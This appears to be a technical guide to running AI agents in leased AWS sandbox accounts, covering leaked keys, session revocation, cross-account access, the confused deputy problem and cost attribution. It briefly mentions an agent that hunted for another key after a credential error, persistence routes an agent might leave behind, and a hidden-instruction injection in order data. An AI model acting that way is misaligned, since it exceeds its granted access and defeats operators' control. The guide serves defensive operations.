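The three-person agency that lost $14,000 in a day had been experimenting with a chatbot on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that provides AI models. InfoQ, citing AWS consultant Tobias Schmidt, reports that the team reused existing access keys and left them on a virtual machine, where the attackers found them. The chatbot was supposed to use Haiku, a small Claude model, and cost less than $100. But the keys gave full access to Bedrock, and AWS has made all models available by default since 2025, so the attackers could use far more expensive ones.

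A separate account would not have stopped the theft. Static keys work from anywhere, and the attackers used permissions that these keys were meant to have, so they didn't need to cross an account boundary. They could have used Bedrock just as easily with keys from a separate account. If that account had belonged to the agency's organization, the charges would have gone to the same bill.

The separate account would have made it easier to block every model except Haiku, because an SCP could have done so without affecting anything else the agency ran. The new account would have had to be a member account, because SCPs don't restrict the management account, and a company that small may well have only one account. The agency could also have limited the keys to Haiku without opening another account. Either way, the attackers could still have run up a bill with Haiku, though probably a smaller one.

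InfoQ also recommends replacing static keys with roles, whose credentials soon expire. This would have limited how long the attackers could use any credentials they copied. But it would have helped less if they had stayed on the machine, because a machine with a role receives new credentials automatically and they could have kept collecting them.

A short lease would have limited the loss if the wipe had removed the keys promptly. At their average rate of $583 an hour, the attackers would have spent about $194 in 20 minutes, compared with the full $14,000 under a 24-hour lease.

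Attackers can do a lot with a leaked key before anyone reacts. zabuqasem's digest summarizes experiments in which AI agents started with a leaked AWS key and copied out stored data in about a minute, partly by finding credentials for another account in a storage bucket. cloudmagazin (2026) describes a real attack from November 2025, investigated by the security company Sysdig, in which the attacker used a stolen key to gain full administrator access in eight minutes. The attacker then ran AI models at the victim's expense and started a machine that cost about €30 an hour. cloudmagazin calls the speed an outlier, made possible by a long-lived key and an administrator role attached to the wrong function.

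A one-hour credential would have remained valid throughout either sequence. Short expiry prevents a thief from using a stolen key a week later, but the agent's permissions determine what the thief can do in the first few minutes.

### Counting the roles

Credential sprawl occurs when keys, roles and trust relations grow too numerous for anyone to keep track of. Separate accounts can cause it even when every credential is temporary, because each account needs its own roles. An operator with n accounts and r roles in each has n × r roles, each with a trust policy.

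Suppose each sandbox account has four roles: one for the agent, one for the cleaning program, one for managers who inspect frozen accounts and one for auditors. A pool of 77 accounts then has 308 roles. If the 77 agents shared one account and each had its own role, the account would have 80 roles, because it would need only one of each of the other three.

Editing all 308 trust policies by hand would be risky. An administrator who makes a mistake in one edit out of every hundred would get about three policies wrong, and would have less than a 5% chance of getting them all right.

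With a template, the operator writes the four roles once and a tool applies them 77 times, so the operator maintains four definitions however many accounts there are. AWS's *Set Up Team Development Environment Access Controls* shows how to do this for a permissions boundary, which AWS installs in every account in an organizational unit, including accounts that join later.

| | 77 accounts by hand | 77 accounts from a template |
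|---|---|---|
| Roles in existence | 308 | 308 |
| Definitions to maintain | 308 | 4 |
| Effect of one mistake | One role is wrong | The same role is wrong in all 77 accounts |

A mistake in the template is easier to find but more serious, so the operator should try each change on one account first. Templates don't prevent drift. An agent with administrator rights can edit any role in its account that an SCP doesn't protect, so a program should regularly compare the actual roles with the template.

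With enough automation, a small team can manage thousands of accounts. The newsletter Last Week in AWS describes one case from an AWS article, in which three people run 6,000 accounts, as "a triumph of automation or a cry for help." If each account had four roles, the team would have 24,000 roles, or 8,000 per person, which is too many to review individually.

Temporary credentials add much less to the burden. A pool that runs 200 six-hour tasks a day would issue about 1,200 one-hour credentials daily, but only about 50 would be valid at a time, and the rest would need no attention. If each task instead created a static key and the cleanup missed 1% of them, 730 forgotten keys would still work after a year.

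#### What the measurements show

Good measurements of this problem are scarce. Government News' *The promise and peril of agentic AI in government* reports survey research from 2025 in which 64% of AI agents needed more than one identity to reach the data and systems they used. The exact figure deserves caution because the article promotes identity-security software, and security vendors have an interest in making the problem look large. Still, it is plausible that agents often need several identities, since an agent that works with a cloud, a code host and a database usually needs a credential for each.

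The Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing AI Workloads in AWS* cites Sysdig's finding that thieves running AI models on victims' accounts pushed some victims' costs toward $100,000 a day. It calls such use the main motive for stealing credentials from AWS customers who run AI. Sysdig sells tools that detect these attacks, and its figure describes severe cases and doesn't measure how often keys leak.

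Official bodies have so far offered advice but no counts. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and cyber agencies from other countries, recommends that operators keep a registry of agents, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent or key missing from it. It also advises against letting agents change their own privileges. NIST's cybersecurity center, the NCCoE, is still collecting comments for its project on agents' identities, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is the US government's current term for AI).

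An operator could also check the registry against AWS's logs. If the registry lists 50 agents and the logs show 63 active agent identities, 13 need an explanation. This count is more useful for running a pool than an industry survey.

### What can outlast a lease

When a lease freezes or ends, the leasing software removes the holder's access to the account. This prevents new sign-ins but doesn't end sessions that are already open. AWS's *Understanding authentication sessions in IAM Identity Center* explains that these continue until they expire, which can take up to 12 hours. A frozen account may therefore still have open sessions for up to half a day after the freeze, although CDDO assumes it has none.

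At the DN42 agent's average rate, another 12 hours would cost about $3,260. With a broker that issues one-hour sessions, the worst case would be $272.

The agent may also have left other ways in:

- A new user with a static key can sign in until someone deletes the key.
- A machine or function with its own role receives new credentials for as long as it runs.
- A role whose trust policy admits an outside account or identity provider lets that outsider return.
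- A token for an outside service, such as a code host, keeps working there whatever happens to the AWS account. An agent that signed up for several services through Stripe Projects could leave one at each.
- Access that someone in the account has delegated to another company's product has its own end date. AWS's *Revoke Temporary delegation access* describes how to end it early.

AWS checks permissions on every request, so the operator can stop old sessions without waiting for them to expire. If an SCP denies every action in the account, the credentials still exist but the agent can't do anything with them.

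#### Checks at a freeze

1. Stop the broker from issuing credentials for this lease. This has to come first, because AWS's tool for canceling a role's older sessions doesn't affect sessions that begin afterward.
2. Attach an SCP that denies every action except by the managers and the leasing system. AWS's *Revoke active IAM role sessions created by permission sets* recommends keeping such a rule in place for at least 12 hours, since a session that is still valid would otherwise start working again. The operator has to write the rule in advance to be able to use it quickly.
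3. If the agent signed in through Identity Center, delete its active session before disabling its user. In the opposite order, the operator can no longer end the session from the console without enabling the user again.
4. Stop the machines, scheduled jobs and groups that start replacements, since the SCP doesn't turn them off.
5. Search the logs for every user, key, role and identity provider created during the lease, and note whom each one admits.
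6. Revoke the outside tokens. This is much easier if the broker issued them and kept a list.
7. After a few minutes, try a harmless request with an old session and confirm that AWS refuses it. Changes to permissions can take that long to reach all of AWS's systems.

#### Checks at a wipe

1. Confirm that no users or static keys remain, apart from any the operator put there.
2. Compare the trust policy and permissions of every surviving role with the template. A familiar name doesn't prove that nobody has changed the role.
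3. Check the remaining identity providers. The wipe deliberately spares the one that the sign-in service uses, so the operator should confirm that it is the original and the only one.
4. Review the list of things the wipe skips. If an administrator has added a whole type of resource after a failed wipe, the wipe will also spare anything of that type the agent made, so it is safer to name the individual resource.
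5. Confirm that the outside tokens no longer work, and remove the agent from the registry if its job is over.
6. Wait until the last holder's longest possible session has expired before leasing the account again. Otherwise, an old session might work again once the account returns to active use, this time among the next holder's resources.

The last check increases the number of accounts the pool needs. With 200 six-hour tasks a day and a one-hour wipe, a 12-hour wait after each wipe would raise the average number of occupied accounts from 58 to 158. If the broker limits sessions to one hour, a one-hour wait is enough, and the average rises only to 67.

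## Access to data and services in other accounts

Some tasks can't be done in an empty account. Suppose a company's order-processing program crashes on certain orders, and an agent with a six-hour lease has to reproduce the crash. The agent needs three things from other accounts: the program's private container image (a file that bundles a program with everything it needs to run), the encrypted dataset of orders, and an internal pricing service that the program calls. AWS blocks access to each resource until both the agent's account and the account that owns the resource allow it.

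### The permissions on both sides

AWS keeps container images in a registry called ECR, files in S3 buckets and encryption keys in its Key Management Service (KMS). The table is for an agent that reaches the pricing service by taking on a role in the service's account.

| What the agent needs | Permission in the sandbox account | Permission in the owner's account | What happens if one is missing |
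|---|---|---|---|
| Registry login | ecr:GetAuthorizationToken | None | The login fails |
| Private image | Two download actions, ecr:BatchGetImage and ecr:GetDownloadUrlForLayer | The same two, in the repository's policy | The download fails |
| Files in the dataset | s3:GetObject | The same, in the bucket's policy | Access denied for s3:GetObject |
| Encryption key | kms:Decrypt | The same, in the key's policy | Access denied, even though the bucket's policy is right |
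| Role for the pricing service | sts:AssumeRole | The same, in the role's trust policy | Access denied for sts:AssumeRole |
| Network route and private name | A connection from the sandbox's network | The owner's acceptance of that connection | A timeout or an unknown name, with no permission error |

In total, this access requires nine permissions and a network link. An agent with administrator rights in its own account already has the five permissions needed on the sandbox side, including the one for the encryption key, according to AWS's *Why do cross-account users receive Access Denied errors*. Only the owners can grant the other four.

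People often forget the encryption key because it has its own policy, separate from the bucket's. AWS's *Allowing users in other accounts to use a KMS key* (2026) explains that the key's policy and the caller's policy must both allow access. It also explains that some operations, including scheduling the key's deletion, never work from another account, whatever the policies allow. A careless grant therefore can't let an agent in a sandbox account destroy the key and make the whole dataset unreadable.

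No policy change will let the agent read files that the owner encrypted with the key that AWS manages for S3. Only identities in the owner's account can read those files, according to AWS's *Troubleshoot access denied (403 Forbidden) errors in Amazon S3*. The owner has to encrypt the files again with a key of their own or send the agent a copy.

### What the agent learns from an error

If both accounts belong to the same organization, S3's error message usually includes the type of policy at fault. A missing bucket permission, for example, produces the phrase "because no resource-based policy allows the s3:GetObject action." If the accounts are in different organizations, the agent sees only "Access Denied." Keeping sandbox accounts in a separate organization for safety therefore makes these faults harder to diagnose.

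AWS's *Troubleshoot access denied error messages* adds that an error message names only one type of policy even when several types deny the request. An agent that lacks both the bucket permission and the encryption key permission will probably find out about them one at a time. If the data's owner takes three hours to answer each request, the two requests use up the whole six-hour lease. It is better to test every item in the table with a short program before the lease starts.

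AWS's troubleshooting steps are mostly to add the missing permission or remove the denial. An agent that looks up its error will find this advice, and if it has administrator rights, it can make these changes inside its own account. It can't change the owner's policies, so its instructions should be to report the missing permission and stop. The PocketOS agent responded to a credential problem by searching for another key.

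### Grants that stop working after a wipe

The owner can grant access to the whole sandbox account or to one role in it. Granting access to one role is safer, because an agent with administrator rights can share account-wide access with any identity it creates. But if the wipe deletes the role and a template recreates it under the same name, the grant no longer works.

This happens because AWS replaces the role's name with a unique internal ID when the owner saves the policy, and the new role has a different ID. This prevents someone from gaining access by deleting a trusted role and creating their own with the same name. After the old role is deleted, it appears in the owner's policy as a string of random characters because AWS can no longer match the ID to a role.

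For accounts in a pool, the simplest solution is to exclude the role named in the grants from the wipe and use an SCP to stop agents from editing it. Otherwise, the leasing program has to create the role at the start of each lease and then request new grants. ECR rejects a registry or repository policy that names a role that doesn't exist yet, according to AWS's *How do I allow a secondary account to push or pull images*.

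### Four ways to supply what is missing

#### Copying data in

The owner can run a program that selects the failing orders, replaces the customers' names and addresses, and writes the result to a bucket in the sandbox, so the agent needs no access to the original data. At one gigabit per second, copying 100 gigabytes takes about 13 minutes and a terabyte about 2.2 hours, but a few thousand orders would take almost no time. Writing and checking the masking program is most of the work.

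Masking can also remove the fault that someone is trying to reproduce. The agent that ran up a $50,000 bill had encountered a corrupted empty value, which a masking program that filled in blank fields would have replaced.

#### Read-only access to the original

Read-only access avoids this problem and takes only minutes to set up once the owner agrees. The agent can't damage the original, but it can read everything the grant covers and copy it elsewhere. AWS advises customers to assume that an agent could use any permission it has. Barking Iguana's *Cross-Account S3 With Customer-Managed KMS*, a worked example on a personal blog, recommends naming the exact bucket and encryption key in the caller's policy instead of using an asterisk. The owner can narrow the grant further to one folder.

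AWS also recommends a "data perimeter," a set of rules that let only trusted identities access trusted resources from trusted networks. One such rule could stop the sandbox account from writing to any bucket outside the organization. It wouldn't stop the agent from posting the data to a website. Preventing that requires a limit on outgoing internet traffic.

Reading data also costs money, and the bucket's owner normally pays. An agent that rereads the dataset in a loop therefore spends money that doesn't count toward its own account's budget. S3's Requester Pays setting moves the request and transfer charges to the agent's account. The agent then has to include an extra parameter in each request, or S3 returns an access denied error.

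#### A hub account

A company can also put shared images and datasets in one hub account that every sandbox can read. Setting up the hub takes longer than granting access once, but each new sandbox then needs only one connection.

The hub must let agents download images but not upload them. AWS's example policy for sharing with a second account allows both, and the version for a whole registry covers every repository in the region. If a company copied that policy, any agent could replace an image that all the others run. AWS's *Private repository policy examples in Amazon ECR* includes a download-only policy that lists just the two download actions in the table above. An answer on AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer site, uses a similar policy for a central "artifacts" account.

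#### A blueprint

A blueprint could set up a stand-in for the pricing service when the lease starts. The stand-in would return invented prices, so the agent wouldn't need a connection to the real service.

Someone has to write the blueprint and keep it up to date, and creating its resources delays every lease. A database can take ten minutes or more to create, which matters little in a six-hour lease but takes up at least half of a 20-minute one. AWS notes that changes to a lease template, including its blueprint, don't affect existing leases, so agents with existing leases keep any blueprint mistakes the company has since fixed. If one of the blueprint's resources runs the private image, that resource still needs access to the image.

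| Method | Setup work | Delay for each lease | Effect on the blast radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked copy | A masking program for each dataset | Seconds to hours, depending on size | The agent can leak or delete the copy |
| Read-only access | Permissions on both sides for each source | Minutes, plus the owner's response time | The agent can leak everything it can read |
| Hub account | A new account and a way to publish to it | Almost none | Every agent can read what the hub shares, and a bad image reaches all of them |
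| Blueprint | A template that someone maintains | Minutes to build | Little, unless the template contains secrets or real data |

For the crash, the best combination is probably the image from a hub, a masked sample of the failing orders and a blueprint for the pricing service. The owner should allow direct reading only if the masked sample doesn't reproduce the crash.

Even this combination goes beyond what many companies allow in a sandbox. According to AWS, they typically keep out non-public data and proprietary code, including finished programs. AWS recommends a separate development environment for work that needs either. A company could follow this advice by leasing accounts for such work from a second pool, with narrower permissions and less internet access.

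### Counting the grants

If each of n sandbox accounts needs access to each of m source accounts, the company needs up to n × m grants. With a hub, each source needs one grant to publish to it and each sandbox needs one to read from it, for a total of about n + m.

| Sandbox accounts | Source accounts | Direct grants | Grants through a hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 3 | 30 | 13 |
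| 77 | 5 | 385 | 82 |

Each grant in the table can require several permissions. Access to an encrypted dataset requires two in each of the two accounts, so 385 direct grants of this kind would require 1,540 permissions.

The owner's policy can replace its long list of accounts with a single condition that admits every account in the organization. AWS re:Post suggests this for registry policies that have grown too big, but warns that every account in the organization will then have access. AWS has a similar condition for organizational units, and it would work well with leases. If the hub admitted only accounts in Innovation Sandbox's Active unit, access would begin with the lease and stop when the lease froze or ended, without anyone editing the policy.

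A hub is a shared point of failure. If it goes down, any blueprint that needs one of its images can't deploy, which ends the lease. At 200 tasks a day, about eight leases would fail every hour, or more if a program kept retrying them. An attacker who could replace an image in the hub could run code in every account that used that image. Only the company's build system should be able to publish there, and blueprints should identify each image by its fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters the contents.

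This hub should also be separate from the account that runs the leasing software. CDDO's *ISB Core Architecture* shows that this software can delete resources in every sandbox account. If the shared images were stored in the same account as the software, more people and programs would need to use that account.

### The confused deputy

A hub or broker acts for many agents, so one agent could trick it into using its access on another's behalf. This is the confused deputy problem. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* illustrates it with Example Corp, an imaginary company that monitors its customers' cloud spending:

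1. A customer creates a role that trusts Example Corp's account and gives Example Corp the role's name.
2. A second customer learns or guesses that name, which isn't secret, and presents the role to Example Corp as its own.
3. Example Corp takes on the role and unwittingly gives the second customer access to the first customer's account.

AWS receives a valid request from Example Corp each time, so the trust policy alone doesn't distinguish between the two customers. An external ID fixes this. Example Corp assigns 12345 to the first customer and 67890 to the second, and the first customer's trust policy accepts only requests that include 12345. If the second customer gives Example Corp the first customer's role, Example Corp sends 67890 with the request and AWS refuses it. Example Corp has to choose the IDs itself, because otherwise the second customer could choose 12345.

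A broker that can enter 77 sandbox accounts has the same weakness. An agent in account 15 might ask it for credentials to a role in account 12, by mistake or because someone told it to. The broker should look up the account in the lease record and ignore any role name the agent supplies. It can also send an external ID from that record. If a bug lets the wrong role name through, the ID won't match and AWS will refuse the request.

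The external ID doesn't help when someone tricks the agent itself. Suppose one of the failing orders contains hidden instructions to upload the dataset to a website. If the agent followed them, it would be using its own access in the normal way, so every ID would match. Only narrower permissions or a limit on outgoing traffic would protect the data.

AWS services can be confused deputies too. If a company's central log bucket accepts records from CloudTrail without conditions, a stranger who knows the bucket's name can have CloudTrail write records from another account to it. A condition in the bucket's policy can restrict CloudTrail to records from the company's organization. For a pool of accounts, this condition is easier to maintain than a list of account numbers.

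### Quotas, networks and fixed charges

New accounts often start with low quotas. If the crash appears only on a machine with eight processors and the account's quota is five, the agent gets a quota error that more permissions won't fix. AWS may take from minutes to days to approve an increase. Pooled accounts have an advantage because an increase stays with the account after a wipe. But the increase also lets every later holder spend faster, so the company might keep a few accounts with higher quotas for the tasks that need them.

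AWS suggests an alert whenever someone connects a sandbox account to another network through peering, Transit Gateway or PrivateLink. Peering and Transit Gateway join whole networks, while PrivateLink can expose a single service, so it is the best choice if the agent needs the real pricing service. PrivateLink also works when every sandbox uses the same internal addresses, as accounts built from one template often do, whereas peering doesn't allow overlapping addresses.

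The service's private name may still not work in the sandbox. A name such as "pricing.internal" works only in networks that the company has linked to its private directory of names. When the name fails, the agent might conclude that the service is down. The blueprint can prevent this by setting up the name along with the connection.

Some network equipment costs money whether or not the agent uses it. At AWS's 2025 prices in its main American regions, a gateway that lets private machines reach the internet cost about $33 a month, each PrivateLink connection in a single data-center zone cost about $7, and an encryption key cost $1. One gateway, two connections and a key would cost about $48 a month for each account, or $3,700 for a pool of 77.

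If a blueprint creates these items at the start of a lease and the wipe deletes them afterward, the company pays for them only while an account is on lease. A six-hour lease would cost about 40 cents, and 200 such leases a day would cost about $2,400 a month. Sharing one gateway would be cheaper, but it would connect the sandboxes to a common network. AWS charges for logging and threat detection mostly by volume, so they cost little in an idle account and more in one where an agent makes thousands of requests.

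### How finished work leaves

Once the agent has found the bug and written a fix, the company can rebuild the work in production from code or take the whole account out of the pool. AWS's *Use cases* describes developers building a proof of concept in Innovation Sandbox before moving to a pipeline, the automated process that tests and deploys code. For an agent's work, the steps could be:

1. The agent saves its code and templates to a repository outside the account.
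2. The pipeline builds them in a clean account and runs the tests. This exposes anything that worked only because the agent had set it up by hand.
3. A person reviews the code and a list of the resources that the change would create, alter or delete.
4. The pipeline deploys the change with its own role in production. The agent never holds that role.

The reviewer should look closely at permissions that contain an asterisk, roles that trust outside accounts, and names left over from the sandbox. A template that still refers to the masked dataset or the invented prices could pass its tests and then fail with real customers. The review must be thorough because the code will run with production permissions that the agent itself couldn't use.

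Taking the account out of the pool is faster, and AWS lets an administrator do it while an agent is still using the account. This preserves everything in the account, including anything unwanted.

| | Rebuilding from code | Keeping the account |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Those in the reviewed templates | Everything in the account, including what the agent made by hand |
| Data | Only what someone chooses to copy | All of it |
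| Users, keys and roles | Those in the templates | Every one that the agent created |
| Access to other accounts | New grants for production | Any old grants that name the account |
| The leasing software's access | None | The cleanup role, until someone removes it |

An ejected account keeps its cleanup role until an administrator moves the account out of the sandbox organizational unit and AWS deletes what the leasing software installed in it. Until then, the leasing software's central account can still use that role to delete resources in what has become a production account. After the move, the sandbox's SCPs no longer apply, so the administrator should attach production's own and check the account's roles before it handles any real orders.

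## Attributing cost to agents and tasks

Every charge on an AWS bill carries an account number. If only one agent uses an account, the company can add up that account's charges to see what the agent spent there. Google Cloud projects and Azure subscriptions work the same way. A company can instead put several agents in one account and separate their costs with tags, but somebody has to attach the tags to each resource.

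### One invoice, split both ways

An agent can omit or misspell a tag. AWS doesn't apply a tag to usage from before it was attached, and some charges don't belong to any resource that can be tagged. An administrator also has to activate each type of tag in the billing console, and the activation can take a day or two to take effect.

Suppose agents A and B together run up $34 in a week:

| Charge | Cost | Account | Tag on the charge |
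|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | $12.00 | A | agent-a |
| Disk that the agent forgot to tag | $1.50 | A | None |
| Database, before the agent tagged it | $2.00 | A | None |
| Database, after the agent tagged it | $4.00 | A | agent-a |
| Virtual machine | $9.00 | B | agent-b |
| Load balancer | $3.00 | B | agnet-b |
| Monitoring requests, which can't carry a tag | $2.50 | B | None |

A spent $19.50 and B spent $14.50, according to their accounts. Tags attribute only $16 to A and $9 to B, leaving $9 unattributed. The company could divide that $9 in proportion to the tagged costs, but A would then pay $21.76 and B only $12.24, so B would benefit from its own poor tagging.

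A company can reduce these errors by having its templates attach tags automatically and using service control policies (SCPs) to block some untagged resources. Tags are still useful for dividing costs within an account or grouping costs across several, but they supplement the basic record. AWS's *Using the monthly cost allocation report* describes a report that lists usage by account and adds a column for each type of tag.

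### What the account number leaves out

By default, AWS shares some discounts across an organization. If the production team has paid in advance for capacity it isn't using, the discount may apply to an agent's machine, which then appears to cost almost nothing. The same task could cost full price a week later. A company comparing two agents should therefore use list prices, even if it charges departments what it paid.

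Credits and refunds can change the record after a task ends, as happened with the DN42 bill. According to AWS's *Troubleshooting Cost and Usage Reports*, Cost Explorer automatically includes refunds, credits and support fees that AWS applies after closing a bill. The more detailed Cost and Usage Report includes them only if the customer has turned on automatic refresh, so the two can show different totals for the same month.

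Organizations need a rule for dividing shared charges. Under the British Cabinet Office's *AWS hosting recharge policies (FY 2026 to 2027)*, each team pays for its own account, plus a 5% service fee, about 2% for shared infrastructure and 7% to 10% for AWS support. The Cabinet Office also passes on a 22% discount. A team with $100 of usage at list price would pay about $92 to $95, depending on the support charge. Anyone requesting an account has to name a finance contact and a technical lead, which would be a sensible requirement for agents' accounts too.

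A single charge from AWS Marketplace, where other companies sell software billed through AWS, may cover several projects. The database company Zilliz tells customers that projects in one Zilliz organization share a Marketplace bill. Customers who want separate bills have to set up separate Zilliz organizations, each with its own subscription. Giving each agent its own AWS account doesn't split the bill if all the agents use the same Zilliz organization.

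The largest cost missing from the agent's AWS account is often the model the agent runs on. If the company buys the model directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, the cost appears on the bill from that provider. Even if the model comes from Amazon Bedrock, the agent may call it through a shared gateway in another account, where the cost then appears.

### Recording who called the model

AWS says Bedrock's charges can appear as a single line on the bill when several teams share an account. In April 2026, AWS began letting customers divide these charges by the user or role that made each call, according to *Amazon Bedrock now supports cost allocation by IAM user and role* (2026). AWS's *Using IAM principal for cost allocation* explains that the billing export can include a column with the caller's identity. It can also include the caller's tags, such as a team or cost center.

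The customer has to set this up before the agents start work. Existing exports don't gain the identity data retroactively, so the customer has to create a new export, according to AWS's *IAM principal attribution*. In August, AWS extended the feature to another address where Bedrock accepts calls (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock expands IAM principal cost allocation to the bedrock-mantle endpoint*, 2026).

If 50 agents call Bedrock through one gateway with one role, the record shows only the gateway. AWS News Feed's *Introducing granular cost attribution for Amazon Bedrock* (2026) notes that a gateway has to open a separate session for each user to tell users apart. For agents, the gateway could open a session for each task and put the task number in the session's name, as the credential broker can.

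AWS can also assign costs using details from the staff directory, such as department and cost center, through a December 2025 feature described in FinOps Weekly's *AWS FinOps Updates*. The feature covers subscription and on-demand fees that AWS can link to an individual user. This could help a company track the cost of coding assistants it buys for each employee, but it would put the agent's costs under the employee's name.

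| Method | What it separates well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Account number | Nearly all cloud charges, if the account has one holder | Shared charges, models billed elsewhere, successive holders |
| Resource tags | Parts of a project, or one project across several accounts | Missing, misspelled and late tags, and charges that can't carry one |
| Caller's identity | Bedrock calls by each user or role | Virtual machines, other companies' models, agents that share a role |
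| A session for each task | Bedrock calls by each task | The same machines and outside models |
| Staff directory details | Fees that AWS can link to a user | Which agent or task the user was running |

Identity records are a good alternative for an agent that does little besides call a model on Bedrock. An agent that also builds things needs its own account or careful tagging, because the identity column doesn't cover the machines the agent starts.

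### The full cost of one task

The cost of a task has three parts:

task cost = cloud resources + model calls + share of fixed charges

The agent that has six hours to reproduce a crash in an order-processing program uses an eight-processor machine at about $0.36 an hour. Its network connections and encryption key cost about $0.40 for the lease. It calls its model 40 times, sending an average of 50,000 tokens and receiving 2,500 each time. Suppose the model costs $3 per million tokens sent and $15 per million received.

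The fixed charges include the cost of running Innovation Sandbox, which is $65.25 a month in one common setup, according to AWS's *Cost*. For a company that runs 200 tasks a day, or 6,000 in a 30-day month, this adds about one cent to each task. The example also adds 7% of the account's charges to cover AWS support.

| Part of the cost | Calculation | Cost | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | 6 hours × $0.36 | $2.16 | The leased account |
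| Network and encryption key | Six hours of fixed charges | $0.40 | The leased account |
| Model calls | 2 million tokens sent and 100,000 received | $7.50 | The model company's bill |
| AWS support | 7% of $2.56 | $0.18 | The company's shared AWS charges |
| Leasing software | $65.25 ÷ 6,000 | $0.01 | The leasing software's account |
| **Total** | | **$10.25** | |

The leased account shows only $2.56, a quarter of the total. A company that measured the agent's cost from this account alone would miss most of it, and a budget on the account wouldn't limit the model calls. If the agent called Bedrock from the leased account instead, the account's recorded costs and its budget would both include those calls.

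Each task's share of the fixed costs depends heavily on the number of tasks. At ten tasks a month, the leasing software would cost $6.53 per task, raising the total per task to about $16.77. At 200 tasks a day, if one task in five fails and failed tasks cost as much as successful ones, each success costs about $12.81. Having a person review the fix for 15 minutes at $60 an hour adds $15, which is more than all the costs in the table combined.

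### Two leases in one day

An account number identifies the holder only if nobody else used the account in the same period. Suppose agent A leases an account on Tuesday morning and spends $12.90. After a wipe, agent B leases it that afternoon and spends $0.60. The daily record shows $13.50 for the account. If both leases lasted six hours and the company divides the cost by time, each agent is charged $6.75, which is more than 11 times what B spent.

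Short tasks make this much worse. A pool of 11 accounts can run 200 20-minute tasks a day, so each account's daily total would cover about 18 tasks.

#### How Innovation Sandbox handles late charges

CDDO's description of the software shows that each lease record holds an account number, a start date and a running total of costs. The software checks costs only while a lease is active or frozen, so the total omits any charge that arrives after the lease ends.

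A team testing Innovation Sandbox for a client confirms this in *Doubts regarding Innovation Sandbox solution by AWS*, a question on AWS re:Post. In the team's example, a user with a one-week lease and a $50 budget spends about $5 a day for six days, then creates something expensive on the last day. The lease's final report may show only $30. The remaining charges appear later on the AWS bill, but nothing links them to the lease. One reply recommends waiting 24 to 48 hours before producing the final report and recycling the account.

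Late charges can also count against the next holder, which is partly why CDDO keeps accounts out of use for 91 days. If an account has a $50 budget and $30 of charges left over from the previous holder, the software could wipe it after the new holder has spent only $20. CDDO's approval program would then treat the new holder as having gone over budget.

CDDO also runs a separate program that produces a cost report for each finished lease. By default, the program waits eight hours, then queries Cost Explorer for the account's costs between the lease's start and end dates, according to CDDO's *Cost Tracking* (2026).

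An eight-hour wait is probably too short. AWS's *Exploring your data using Cost Explorer* explains that costs reflect usage up to the previous day and that some data arrives even later. If a 24-hour lease ends at noon on Tuesday, a report at 8 p.m. could miss everything since midnight, or half the lease. CDDO can lengthen the wait to up to seven days. A company could also issue a provisional report quickly and a final one after AWS closes the month's bill.

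#### Separating the leases without a long rest

Hourly data would help, and Cost Explorer can provide it, but customers must opt in and AWS keeps only the past 14 days. The Cost and Usage Report can keep hourly records for longer and can include the ID of each resource. A charge that arrives days late still shows when the usage took place, so the company can assign it to the right lease.

A program could divide the charges like this:

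1. If a charge names a resource, find out from AWS's logs when someone created it, and assign the charge to the lease that was running then. This works because the wipe deletes the old resources and new ones get new IDs.
2. If the charge names no resource, use the hour of usage. Count the wipe as part of the previous lease.
3. If two leases share that hour, or the charge covers a longer period, put it in a shared cost for the whole pool.

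In the example, this would correctly assign nearly all of A's $12.90 and B's $0.60. The shared cost should stay small, so a sudden increase would be a reason to check the method.

The company still shouldn't use a reused account's raw daily total to enforce the next holder's budget. If it has no program like this, it can at least lease each account only to agents from the same department. Some of one task's costs may then be recorded under another, but the right department will pay. Innovation Sandbox supports this kind of accounting through "cost report groups," which AWS describes as a way to charge departments, projects or teams. An administrator can require every lease template to have a cost report group.

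### Checking a hackathon's figures

The AI hackathon at a European telecommunications company is one of the few cases with published spending figures for a large set of leased accounts. The organizers created 246 accounts for 213 confirmed participants. AWS reports that total infrastructure costs stayed under $2,000 and that 89% of accounts stayed within a $100 budget.

These figures can't all describe the same accounts. If 11% of the 246 accounts spent more than $100 each, about 27 accounts spent more than $2,700 in total. The figures still conflict if each of the 213 participants had one account, because 11% would be about 23 accounts, with total spending of more than $2,300.

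If the total was under $2,000, fewer than 20 accounts can have spent more than $100. The 11% must then be a share of no more than about 180 accounts, unless the total leaves out some spending or one of the figures is wrong. The share may come from a smaller group, since the first day's dashboard shows only 38 active accounts, and 11% of those is about four, which would fit within the total. But one of the figures could also be a simple mistake, since the article's text gives peak keynote attendance as 153 while its dashboard shows 353 people at one keynote.

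The same dashboard shows total spending of $10 on the first day, or about 26 cents per active account. AWS describes the dashboard as "real-time," but because billing data lags, the $10 may be only a small part of what participants had spent by then.

The low total is encouraging, since even $2,000 spread over 246 accounts would average only about $8 each. But it doesn't show that the budgets kept spending low, because many participants may have used their accounts very little.

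### Amazon's $1.8 million overrun

Even a correct cost record doesn't limit spending unless somebody acts on it. Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed project that used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to match information about authors with product listings, according to TechSpot's *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. The project went 860% over budget, and nobody noticed for five months.

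An overrun of 860% implies an original budget of about $187,500. If Amazon spent the $1.8 million evenly over five months, it spent about $12,000 a day and passed the budget after 16 days. A one-day billing lag would hardly have mattered. Even someone who checked the bill once a month could have caught the problem more than three months earlier.

The reports don't establish whether the project had its own account or whether anyone received an alert. Poor attribution may have contributed. A senior employee told the Financial Times that it was "difficult to figure out how much anything [AI related] costs." But Amazon had a budget for this project and was eventually able to compare the spending with it. Somebody needed to make that comparison every week and have the authority to stop the work.

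A financial auditing tool also cost about $541,000 more than expected, and a system for speeding up deliveries cost an extra $134,000. Amazon took more than two weeks to notice the second overrun. The company calls these small, isolated examples and objects to treating them as typical of how its teams use AI. That may be fair, since the reports don't cover the projects that stayed within budget.

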